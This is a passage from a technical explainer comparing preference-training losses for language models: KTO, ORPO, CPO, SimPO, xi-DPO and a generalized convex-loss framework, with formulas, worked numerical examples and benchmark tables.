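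$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

The last prompt gets the first response. Matched pairs would be worse because people often selected those responses for being especially good or bad, so their log-ratios tend to be extreme. The estimate is still biased because the mismatched responses come from the dataset, not the policy. It also requires an extra pass through the model and at least two examples per batch. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation recommends at least four because the estimate is poor in smaller batches.

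The weights λ_D and λ_U both default to 1. Their main use is to correct for unequal numbers of desirable examples (n_D) and undesirable examples (n_U). Ethayarajh's group recommends keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, that means setting λ_D between 10 and 15 if λ_U stays at 1.

### Why the reference point is needed

Without z₀, the policy could lower the loss on desirable examples without learning what makes them desirable. Suppose training shifts the policy towards the general style of the dataset and raises the log-ratio of every response by 30, regardless of label or prompt. With z₀ fixed at zero and β = 0.1, the desirable examples have a value of σ(3) = 0.95, so little loss remains to reduce. The undesirable examples have a high loss, but the curve is nearly flat there too, so their updates are only 18% of the maximum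 size. Both kinds of example now contribute little to training, although the policy is no better at distinguishing them than before.

The mismatched pairs contain the same responses, so their average log-ratio and z₀ also rise by 30. Every example then returns to the centre of the curve, where the loss is 0.5 and updates are largest. Training can reduce the loss only by raising the log-ratios of desirable responses above the average and pushing those of undesirable responses below it.

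Like the KL penalty in RLHF, z₀ is a KL divergence, but the program treats it as a constant when computing an update, so training does not directly minimize it. z₀ only determines where each example lies on the curve. If SFT has already trained the model on the same desirable responses, the estimate of z₀ quickly falls to near zero, and users can skip the calculation.

### Experiments with KTO and DPO

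The largest comparison used two families of open models, Pythia and Llama, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The training data combined three public sets of human preferences. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example for KTO, so KTO and DPO trained on the same text. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the dataset responses SFT would have imitated. Contextual AI released 56 models from this work.

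After SFT, KTO performed about as well as DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO models trained without SFT rambled and invented whole conversations. Because SFT normally precedes DPO, KTO's clearest wins are not evidence that it beats DPO as people normally use it. KTO is still useful for skipping SFT, since the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT and KTO together.

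When its training data comes from split pairs, KTO might still benefit from having a good and a bad response to the same prompt. To test this, the group deleted up to 90% of the desirable examples from Llama-7B's training data, so that most undesirable ones no longer had a partner. With λ_D raised to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still beat DPO trained on all the pairs. They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, keeping only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO won 63% of comparisons against the dataset's own responses, while DPO with the full data won 60%. The margins of error overlap, so KTO appears to have done about as well with much less data.

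Human judges found a larger difference between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did. Paid annotators compared each model's answers with the dataset's responses, making 214 comparisons per method. They preferred the answers of the KTO model, which was trained on all the OpenAssistant responses, 73% of the time, and those of the DPO model 62% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65% and 60%, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4's judgements matched those of individual humans only 66–69% of the time, which is a reason to be careful with the other results that depend on it.

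The best-known result comes from Zephyr-β-SFT, a chat model that had been through SFT but not preference training. The group trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback and tested it on math word problems (GSM8K), hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), multilingual questions (TyDiQA) and AlpacaEval 2 without the length correction.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
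| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with −log σ as the loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

KTO scores 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K but 5.3 points lower on TyDiQA, a result that appears only in the paper's appendix. The table also includes only one DPO run, which is not a reliable measure of DPO's best performance because settings can matter almost as much as the choice of method. KTO's own GSM8K score falls from 53.5 to 45.0 when β rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

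Most of KTO's advantage over DPO here seems to come from the shape of its loss, and little of it from dropping pairs. In ablations that change one part of KTO at a time, removing z₀ lowers the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard. Replacing the S-shaped curve with −log σ, the curve DPO uses, lowers the scores by 11.0 and 9.4 points. This version scores within 2.5 points of DPO on every benchmark in the table, even though it still learns from separate labels and has a reference point. If a straight line replaces the curve, updates never shrink, so training can keep lowering the probability of undesirable responses indefinitely, and the BIG-Bench Hard score falls to 6.1.

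### Noisy and contradictory labels

DPO and KTO differ most in how they handle examples that the policy gets badly wrong. In KTO, the weight on an example's update is

$$\lambda_y\, \beta\, \sigma(\beta z)\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big), \qquad z = r(x,y) - z_0$$

This is largest at z = 0 and shrinks towards zero in both directions. With β = 0.1, a desirable response that is 50 below the reference point gets less than 3% of the maximum update weight. A DPO pair with an equally wrong gap of −50 between its log-ratios gets more than 99% of DPO's maximum. If the label is a mistake, it therefore has little effect on KTO training but a large effect on DPO training. Real feedback contains many mistakes, which could explain why the S-shaped curve did so well.

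The same property can also make KTO fail to learn correct but difficult examples, because the loss treats them the same way as mislabelled ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest more passes over the data and a lower β, which widens the part of the curve where updates are large.

They also consider people who disagree. Suppose that a share p of annotators, more than half, prefer response A to response B, and the rest prefer B. The best policy under DPO satisfies

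$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

If the reference model gives B a high enough probability relative to A, B remains more probable even though most people prefer A. With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, this happens when the reference model makes B more than about 58 times as probable as A. For whole responses, that is a difference of only about 4 in log-probability, which a few extra words can produce. KTO's updates raise A relative to B in every such case, as long as the two weights are equal.

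KTO achieves this by dropping the restraint that helps B in DPO. According to the same proof, the best policy under KTO gives A all of the probability whether 51% or 90% of people prefer it, for any value of β. Azar and colleagues criticised DPO for ignoring the reference model when preferences are unanimous. By this proof, KTO ignores it whenever there is a majority, although in practice KTO's updates shrink and training is limited, so it will usually stop before reaching that point. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

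The KTO researchers also argue that pairs leave out information. DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so it can't distinguish two excellent responses from two terrible ones, while labels of desirable or undesirable can. This advantage disappears when the labels come from splitting pairs, because the better of two terrible responses then counts as desirable. The researchers call their own method of splitting pairs naive and say that a more careful one would probably work better.

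The KTO paper therefore recommends the method when feedback comes as single labels, especially if one label is much more common than the other. It predicts that DPO will do better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and concludes that no loss is best in every setting. KTO also suits tasks with automatic checks, since a program can mark an answer right or wrong without comparing it to another. *Step-KTO* (2025) extended the method to individual steps in mathematical solutions, and *MR-Align* (2025) built on it to make reasoning models more factual.

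### How much does the psychology contribute?

Of the three features KTO takes from prospect theory, loss aversion has the least support. The weights on desirable and undesirable examples are both 1 by default. The recommended range for unequal data gives slightly more total weight to desirable examples, which is the opposite of loss aversion. In the Zephyr experiments, halving λ_D, the weight on desirable examples, made undesirable examples count twice as much as desirable ones, close to Kahneman and Tversky's loss aversion estimate of 2.25. The score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 52.6 to 30.5. The authors do suggest that a heavier weight on undesirable examples may help where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic text.

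Some explanations of KTO still appeal to loss aversion, even though its default weights are equal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up, then gives both default weights as 1.0. Hugging Face likewise says the weighting reflects human loss aversion, but elsewhere on the same page presents the weights as a correction for imbalanced data.

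The case for diminishing sensitivity is stronger, because the ablations show that the S-shape matters a lot. But KTO doesn't use the curve that Kahneman and Tversky measured. Theirs is difficult to optimise because its slope becomes infinite at the reference point, so KTO uses the logistic function σ instead. Both curves are S-shaped, but they differ greatly far from the centre. In the human curve, the slope at a distance of 50 is still 63% of the slope at a distance of 1. In KTO's curve with β = 0.1, it is less than 3%. Likely mistakes can have little effect on KTO's training because its curve goes flat. The human curve barely flattens, which makes it closer in this respect to the straight line that failed in the ablations. Flat-ended losses also limit the damage from mislabelled data, which gave machine-learning researchers a reason to use them that has nothing to do with psychology.

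The reference point is useful but not distinctively human either, since subtracting a baseline from a reward is common in reinforcement learning. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend their biased estimate of it by noting that people also judge from the examples that come to mind most easily. The analogy is reasonable, but the estimate uses mismatched pairs because they take little compute. A similar method, binary classifier optimization, can be derived without psychology. It trains the log-ratio to classify responses as good or bad, and its loss is provably an upper bound on DPO's, as *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains.

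The KTO paper says that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text. Prospect theory may have been more useful as a source of ideas than as an explanation of KTO's results, and later work has continued to draw on it. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) used a part of the theory that KTO had left out, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. They added these distortions to DPO, KTO and an online method, and found that the new versions could match online training while using offline data and running up to six times faster.

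## How do ORPO and SimPO work without a reference model?

DPO, IPO and KTO all score a response by its log-ratio, so they need a reference model. Two methods from the spring of 2024 drop it. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) came out in March from KAIST in South Korea. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) followed in May from the University of Virginia and Princeton University. Both score a response by the policy's own probability for it, averaged over the tokens. The reference model also limits how far the policy moves. In its place, ORPO adds an SFT term to the loss, while SimPO relies on a low learning rate and varied training data.

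### ORPO's loss

SFT raises the probability of good responses, but it tends to raise that of bad ones too. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed this in *ORPO* by training a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and was sometimes higher. The SFT loss contains only the tokens of the chosen response, so it doesn't penalise the rejected one. Because both responses answer the same prompt, often in a similar style, a model that learns to write one becomes more likely to write the other.

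ORPO adds a penalty for this to the SFT loss, so that one stage of training does the work of two. It starts from the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, p, and converts it to odds:

$$p(y\mid x) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}, \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)}{1-p(y\mid x)}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens. A mean probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and 0.8 gives odds of 4. The loss is

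$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[-\log p(y_w\mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The part before λ is the SFT loss, averaged over tokens. The part after it, the preference loss, has the same form as the DPO loss but uses log-odds as the scores. If the mean token probability is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the SFT loss is 0.69 and the preference loss is 0.51. At λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, the preference loss adds only 0.05 to the total.

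Using odds instead of probabilities would make almost no difference without the averaging. A 200-token response with a mean token probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and odds and probabilities are practically equal for numbers that small.

Hong and colleagues chose a ratio of odds over a ratio of probabilities because it separates the two responses more gently. Suppose the chosen response has a mean probability of 0.5 and the log of the ratio has to reach 1. The rejected response then has to fall to 0.18 with a probability ratio, but only to 0.27 with an odds ratio. They argue that a model still learning the task through SFT needs the gentler push, because a stronger one suppresses the rejected response's tokens too much and can make the model's text degenerate. In their test on UltraFeedback, the probability ratio quickly drove the average log-probability of rejected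 responses below −4, or less than 2% per token. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

Part of this advantage may come from scale. When Hong and colleagues compared the spread of the two ratios, they multiplied the log of the probability ratio by 0.2 and by 1. With a multiplier of 2, the rejected response in the example would only have to fall to 0.30, a smaller drop than the odds ratio requires. SimPO later used probability ratios with multipliers of 2 and above.

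The paper also mistakenly says that the odds amplify updates for low-probability responses. The formula divides each update by 1 − p, which amplifies updates more for high-probability responses, multiplying them by 1.1 when p is 0.1 and by 10 when p is 0.9. For a given odds ratio, the penalty therefore acts most strongly on rejected responses that the policy is already likely to write, which is probably what a user would want.

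### Results for ORPO

The best-known comparison is with Zephyr-β, a chat model that Hugging Face built from Mistral-7B using SFT on one dataset and then DPO on UltraFeedback. Hong and colleagues trained the same base model with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone. Their model won 11.33% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, or 12.20% when trained on a cleaned version of the data, compared with 10.99% for Zephyr-β. The win rates are not corrected for length, and each has a standard error of almost one point, so neither lead is significant. Even so, ORPO matched a two-stage method using one stage and one dataset.

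ORPO's lead over the paper's own DPO models was much larger. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, reached 6.35% with ORPO and 0.78% with SFT followed by DPO. But the DPO runs were probably weak. The same recipe on Llama-2-7B produced text that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate, although other groups had successfully trained models of that size with DPO. Hong and colleagues used a single β and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the highest rate that the SimPO team later tried. They also trained with DPO for at most three passes over the data, but with ORPO for up to ten on the smaller models.

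"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" makes the comparison at three sizes of Meta's OPT models, using a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters to choose between the answers.

| Model size | ORPO's win rate over DPO, UltraFeedback | ORPO's win rate over DPO, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 48.8% | 41.7% |
| 350 million | 50.5% | 49.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 57.8% | 70.9% |

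ORPO does better as the models grow, but it clearly beats DPO only at the largest size tested. The comparison covers only three small models, so it is weak evidence about models with 7 billion parameters or more.

λ matters a good deal. On Mistral-7B with λ = 0.1, the log-probability of the rejected responses did not fall, and the loss improved because that of the chosen ones rose. With λ = 0.5 the two moved apart, and with λ = 1 both fell while the gap between them widened. The model trained with λ = 1 scored lower than the one with λ = 0.1 on the mathematics, reasoning and extraction questions in MT-Bench, and higher on role play and the humanities. The Mistral models that matched Zephyr-β used 0.1, so their training was mostly SFT with a light preference term.

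Later experiments also weaken the case for skipping the separate SFT stage. When Meng and colleagues used ORPO as a baseline for SimPO, they started from a model that had already been through SFT, because this worked better than starting from the base model. They did so in May 2024, six months before Hong and colleagues presented ORPO at the language-processing conference EMNLP.

### CPO, an earlier loss for translation

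In January 2024, before ORPO appeared, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft released *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced CPO, a machine translation method that also does without a reference model. They wanted to train a model to avoid translations that are good but slightly flawed. For each sentence they collected a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from their own model, ALMA. Two scoring models rated all three, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. The human translation was often not the top-rated one. For translations into English, one scoring model rated GPT-4 above the human translator 79% of the time and the other 54% of the time.

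DPO would have required a second model in memory. Xu and colleagues replaced the reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every response the same probability. The two reference terms in the DPO loss are then equal, so they cancel. With an added SFT term to keep the policy close to the preferred translations, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big) + \ell_w\Big]$$

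Here ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the policy's log-probabilities for the whole chosen and rejected responses. Xu and colleagues justify the change by proving that the preference part of this loss is, apart from a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss, so lowering it also limits the DPO loss. But the proof assumes that DPO's reference model is an ideal policy that already produces the preferred translations. In practice the reference model is the SFT model, so the theorem does not cover DPO as people use it.

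ALMA, trained on about 22,000 sentence pairs with only 0.1% of its parameters updated, matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of a translation competition. Two of the three models that scored the main comparison had also selected the training pairs, so some of the improvement may be specific to those scorers.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* points out that the ORPO and CPO losses are similar. Both combine an SFT term with a comparison of the policy's own scores, but ORPO uses odds and averages log-probabilities over tokens. Averaging fixes a weakness in CPO, whose summed log-probabilities favour short responses regardless of quality. In DPO, the reference model's sum has the same bias and mostly cancels it, but CPO has no reference term to do this.

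### The mismatch between reward and generation

SimPO drops the SFT term as well as the reference model. It addresses a mismatch between how DPO trains a model and how the model generates text. DPO raises the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model for the chosen response above that for the rejected one, but generation depends only on the policy's own probabilities.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose both responses in a pair have 200 tokens, and the reference model gives the chosen one an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and the rejected one −0.8. Suppose DPO training then moves these to −1.1 and −0.9. The log-ratios are 20 and −20, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 4 and the loss is only 0.02. Further training on this pair would change the policy very little, yet the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

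Meng and colleagues found that almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by log-ratio were in the wrong order by average log-probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, released the same month, reports that most leading preference-tuned models give the preferred response the higher likelihood in fewer than 60% of pairs.

SimPO removes the disagreement by using the average log-probability itself as the score:

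$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a_w = \frac{\ell_w}{|y_w|}, \quad a_l = \frac{\ell_l}{|y_l|}$$

Here a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, and γ is the target margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected response's. β is usually between 2 and 2.5, much higher than DPO's 0.1, because it multiplies an average instead of a sum. For a response of 200 tokens, multiplying the average by 2 is the same as multiplying the sum by 0.01.

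With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the values Meng and colleagues used for one Mistral model, the pair in the example has a margin of −0.4 and a loss of 2.13. The weight on its update is 0.88 of the maximum, compared with 0.02 in DPO, so SimPO still makes large updates on this pair. The margin reaches γ when the chosen response leads by 0.8 per token. The loss continues to fall beyond that point, so γ is not a stopping point like IPO's target. Instead, γ keeps updates large for longer.

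γ also takes over one of the reference model's functions. DPO's margin can be rewritten as

$$\beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l) \;-\; \beta\,\big(\ell_w^{\mathrm{ref}} - \ell_l^{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The term on the right contains the reference model's log-probabilities, which don't change during training, so it sets a fixed target margin for each pair. In the example it is −8, so DPO's target can be met even when the chosen response is less probable than the rejected one. SimPO replaces these targets with the same positive number for every pair. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, plotted batch averages of the reference term while training a small model with DPO. The averages stayed within a fairly narrow range, which suggests that a constant is a reasonable substitute, although individual pairs vary more than the averages do.

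It is less clear that removing the mismatch improves the text. Ranking by average log-probability is common in beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and picks the best, but chat models usually sample one token at a time, as Meng and colleagues' models did on AlpacaEval 2. A policy that ranks two existing responses correctly can also still write a poor response of its own.

### SimPO's ablations

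Meng and colleagues tested SimPO's two additions by removing them one at a time. In the table, "Mistral-Base" is Mistral-7B after SFT on public data, then trained on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. "Mistral-Instruct" is Mistral's released chat model, trained on pairs of its own responses, ranked by a reward model. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
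|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Length normalisation is the more important part of SimPO. Without it, SimPO does worse than DPO on both models. When the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, the policy has to inflate the probability of long text to rank it higher. When the chosen response is shorter, it already has the higher probability, so the policy learns little from the pair. Models trained without normalisation wrote long, repetitive answers, and the correlation between response length and average log-probability rose to 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

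The margin adds 4.7 points on Mistral-Base but only 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct. Without the margin (γ = 0), SimPO leads DPO by 1.7 points on Mistral-Base, which is hard to distinguish from noise when each score has a standard error of about one point. As γ increased, the policy ranked a larger share of unseen pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell, and the chosen responses became less probable. Better ranking evidently does not always produce better writing, which counts against the mismatch as a full explanation of SimPO's success.

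Another test suggests that much of the gain on Mistral-Base comes from how the loss treats length. When Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to DPO but kept the reference model, DPO's score rose from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost equal to SimPO's. On Mistral-Instruct, where chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths, the same change lowered DPO's score from 26.8% to 21.7%, so length normalisation can't explain SimPO's lead there.

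Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that SimPO does not close the gap between training and generation either. A model generates text from left to right, so an early mistake affects everything after it, but SimPO and DPO both give every token in a response the same weight. They leave the loss unchanged and cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, which gives early tokens a larger share of the score. To check that this did not reverse the preference labels, they had a model complete the truncated responses. The original preference order held in 91% of cases on UltraFeedback and more often on newer data.

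On Mistral-Base, truncation raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 24.7% and SimPO's from 20.0% to 24.2%, leaving no real difference between them. On Llama-3-8B after SFT, both improved, but SimPO stayed ahead, 33.8% to 28.4%. The early tokens may not fully explain these gains. Truncation also makes the two responses equally long, which removes the length bias from DPO's score, and DPO gained more than SimPO, which already corrected for length.

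### Training without a KL penalty

SimPO has no term that measures the policy's distance from the reference model. Meng and colleagues give three reasons why the policy stays close to it anyway: they use a low learning rate, the preference data cover many subjects and tasks, and large language models can learn new material without losing much of what they know. They measured the KL divergence on chosen responses outside the training set and found it reasonably small. They caution that without explicit regularisation, SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, in which the policy reaches a low loss while its text gets worse, though they did not see this in well-tuned runs.

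Users soon found that the released SimPO versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues repeated the training at several learning rates and tested the models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
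| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat benchmark score by 9 points but lowered the GSM8K score by almost 20. The low learning rate is therefore an essential part of the method, yet setting it too high improves scores on the benchmark researchers most often use to compare these methods. In the same experiment on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the learning rate made little difference. SimPO raised that model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1% to 72.4%, with no loss on GSM8K and a loss of half a point on MMLU. Meng and colleagues do not know why the two models behave so differently.

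A reference model might not have prevented the damage. In an earlier round of tests, which used a different version of GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 68.7 to 49.8 after DPO and to 50.7 after SimPO. It fell only to 64.6 after ORPO, probably because of ORPO's SFT term. In these tests, an SFT term protected existing skills more reliably than DPO's reference model did, but it could also weaken chat performance. When SimPO was given an SFT term in a later round with better-labelled pairs, its GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

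Çağatan and Akgün studied the missing penalty theoretically by replacing the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The best policy is then proportional to e^(r/α), where α is the strength of the bonus, and the unknown normalising constant cancels as it does in DPO. This gives a loss on α log π(y_w|x) − α log π(y_l|x), the same comparison that CPO makes. The two match because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution equals a constant minus the entropy. Length normalisation and γ do not follow from this derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe them as practical additions.

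On this view, SimPO has a regulariser, but it pulls the policy towards randomness instead of towards a model that writes well. To test whether that is enough when a model trains on its own new text, they used reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate where the usual KL penalty worked well, the models with the entropy bonus overoptimised. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the smallest did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its SFT starting point at any setting they tried.

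They explain the failure by what happens when the policy drifts from the reference model. A KL penalty grows with the drift and pulls the policy back, while an entropy bonus grows as the generated text becomes less probable, so it can reward the drift. The experiments covered one task with one run per setting, but the mechanism is plausible, and it limits Meng and colleagues' claim to offline training. Training on a fixed dataset gives the policy fewer ways to exploit its reward than training against a reward model that scores whatever the policy writes.

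Even for offline training, researchers disagree about whether a reference model is necessary. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts SimPO, ORPO and CPO, which omit the reference model, with work that found it necessary because policies without it assigned extreme probabilities and degenerated. The results on Llama-3 and Gemma-2 suggest that both sides can be right, depending on the model and learning rate.

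### Savings in time and memory

Removing the reference model also reduces training time and memory use. On eight H100 graphics processors, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per processor at its peak. Hong and colleagues claim that ORPO needs two forward passes per pair, while DPO needs four. A forward pass computes the probabilities, and a backward pass, which computes the update, takes roughly twice as much computation. Halving the forward passes so removes only about a quarter of the total computation, which is close to the time saving Meng and colleagues measured for SimPO.

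Removing the reference model saves little memory because a frozen model takes up little of it. In typical full training, each policy parameter needs about 16 bytes for its weight, gradient and optimiser records, while each reference parameter needs 2. The reference model therefore takes up about a ninth of the total, before counting the memory for the text itself. Lambert's estimate that removing it saves half would hold only if the weights took up nearly all the memory.

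DPO can save as much memory if the program computes the reference model's log-probabilities separately from training. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but say it is not standard practice. SimPO therefore saves memory only relative to a common implementation of DPO.

The saving in time is harder to eliminate, because DPO still requires running the reference model over the dataset once. If training makes only one pass over the data, this takes as long as running the reference model during training. But a researcher who trains many DPO models on the same pairs can reuse the stored log-probabilities, and the difference almost disappears.

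Tuning SimPO's extra setting, γ, can easily take more compute than the method saves. Meng and colleagues searched two values of β, six of γ and four learning rates for SimPO, against three values of β and four learning rates for DPO. Trying every combination would take 48 runs for SimPO and 12 for DPO.

### Why β and γ are hard to set

The best values of β and γ vary a good deal between models. The ratio γ/β is the lead per token that the chosen response needs to reach the target. In the settings Meng and colleagues selected, this ratio ranges from 0.12 for Mistral-Instruct to 0.8 for Mistral-Base. For one version of Llama-3, they raised β from 2.5 to 10 after changing only the reward model that labelled the pairs.

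*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a May 2026 paper from a group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, offers an explanation. β scales the scores, but it also affects which pairs still influence training. Leaving γ aside, suppose the chosen response leads by 0.5 per token. Raising β from 5 to 10 cuts the size of its update from 0.38 to 0.07. If the chosen response trails by 0.5 instead, the same change raises the update from 4.6 to 9.9. A higher β therefore makes training depend much less on pairs that are already in the right order and more on those in the wrong order, which may be mislabelled. Whether this helps depends on how many of each the dataset contains, which users rarely know in advance.

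γ depends on the data too. If the two responses in a pair are nearly identical, most of their tokens match, and a large margin forces the policy to exaggerate the few differences. Fan and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on pairs with small differences in reward and had GPT-4 judge the results. Its win rate was 3.2% with γ = 6, 46.9% with γ = 3 and 49.5% with γ = 1. On pairs with large differences, γ hardly mattered, and the win rate stayed between 30% and 31.5%.

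This comparison changes two things at once, because β was 2 for the similar pairs and 10 for the others. With γ = 6, the chosen response needed a lead of 3 per token for the similar pairs and 0.6 for the others. A lead of 3 means its average token has to be 20 times as probable as the rejected response's, which would be extreme for any dataset. The experiment supports setting β and γ together more than it supports using a small γ for similar pairs.

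Fan and colleagues' solution is another variant, ξ-DPO. It divides the difference between the two average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum, which cancels β and keeps the result between −1 and 1. The loss is the squared shortfall from a target ξ, and pairs already past the target have almost no influence. Before training, users compute this ratio for every pair and set ξ to a high percentile of the results. On four models, ξ-DPO scored 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 with length control. Users still have to choose the percentile, and Fan and colleagues recommend the 95th for pairs labelled by a strong reward model and the 99.9th for those labelled by a weaker one. The resulting targets ranged from 0.28 to 0.9.

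## Are the variants settings of one formula?

ξ-DPO keeps the outline of SimPO and replaces its score and its loss curve. Most of the earlier variants relate to DPO in the same way, and a formula with a few replaceable parts covers DPO, IPO, CPO, ORPO and SimPO. KTO fits it badly. Several groups have written down such a formula since early 2024, and most of them used it to build more variants.

### A convex function of the margin

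Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, start from the observation that a reward model is a classifier, because it predicts which of two responses people prefer. Statisticians have designed loss functions for two-way classification for decades, and any of them can train a reward model. Putting β times the log-ratio in place of the reward, as DPO does, turns each one into a loss for the policy:

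$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big], \qquad \rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The function f must be convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as the margin grows, and it must slope downwards at zero so that the first updates favour the chosen response. The logistic function gives DPO, the square gives IPO and the hinge gives SLiC. Tang and colleagues prove that, for any such f, the policy with the lowest loss is the optimal RLHF policy for the reward function that minimises the same f. A researcher who takes another such loss from a statistics textbook therefore doesn't need a new proof of equivalence to RLHF. Like DPO's proof, this one holds only at the exact optimum.

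The paper lists three losses that matched no existing preference-training method in February 2024. The table gives the slopes of all six losses at three values of the margin, z = βρ.

| f(z) | Method | Slope at z = −5 | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | −0.99 | −0.50 | −0.007 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Square, (z − 1)² | IPO | −12 | −2 | +8 |
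| Exponential, e^(−z) | None | −148 | −1 | −0.007 |
| Truncated square, max(0, 1 − z)² | None | −12 | −2 | 0 |
| Savage, 1/(1 + e^z)² | None | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.0001 |

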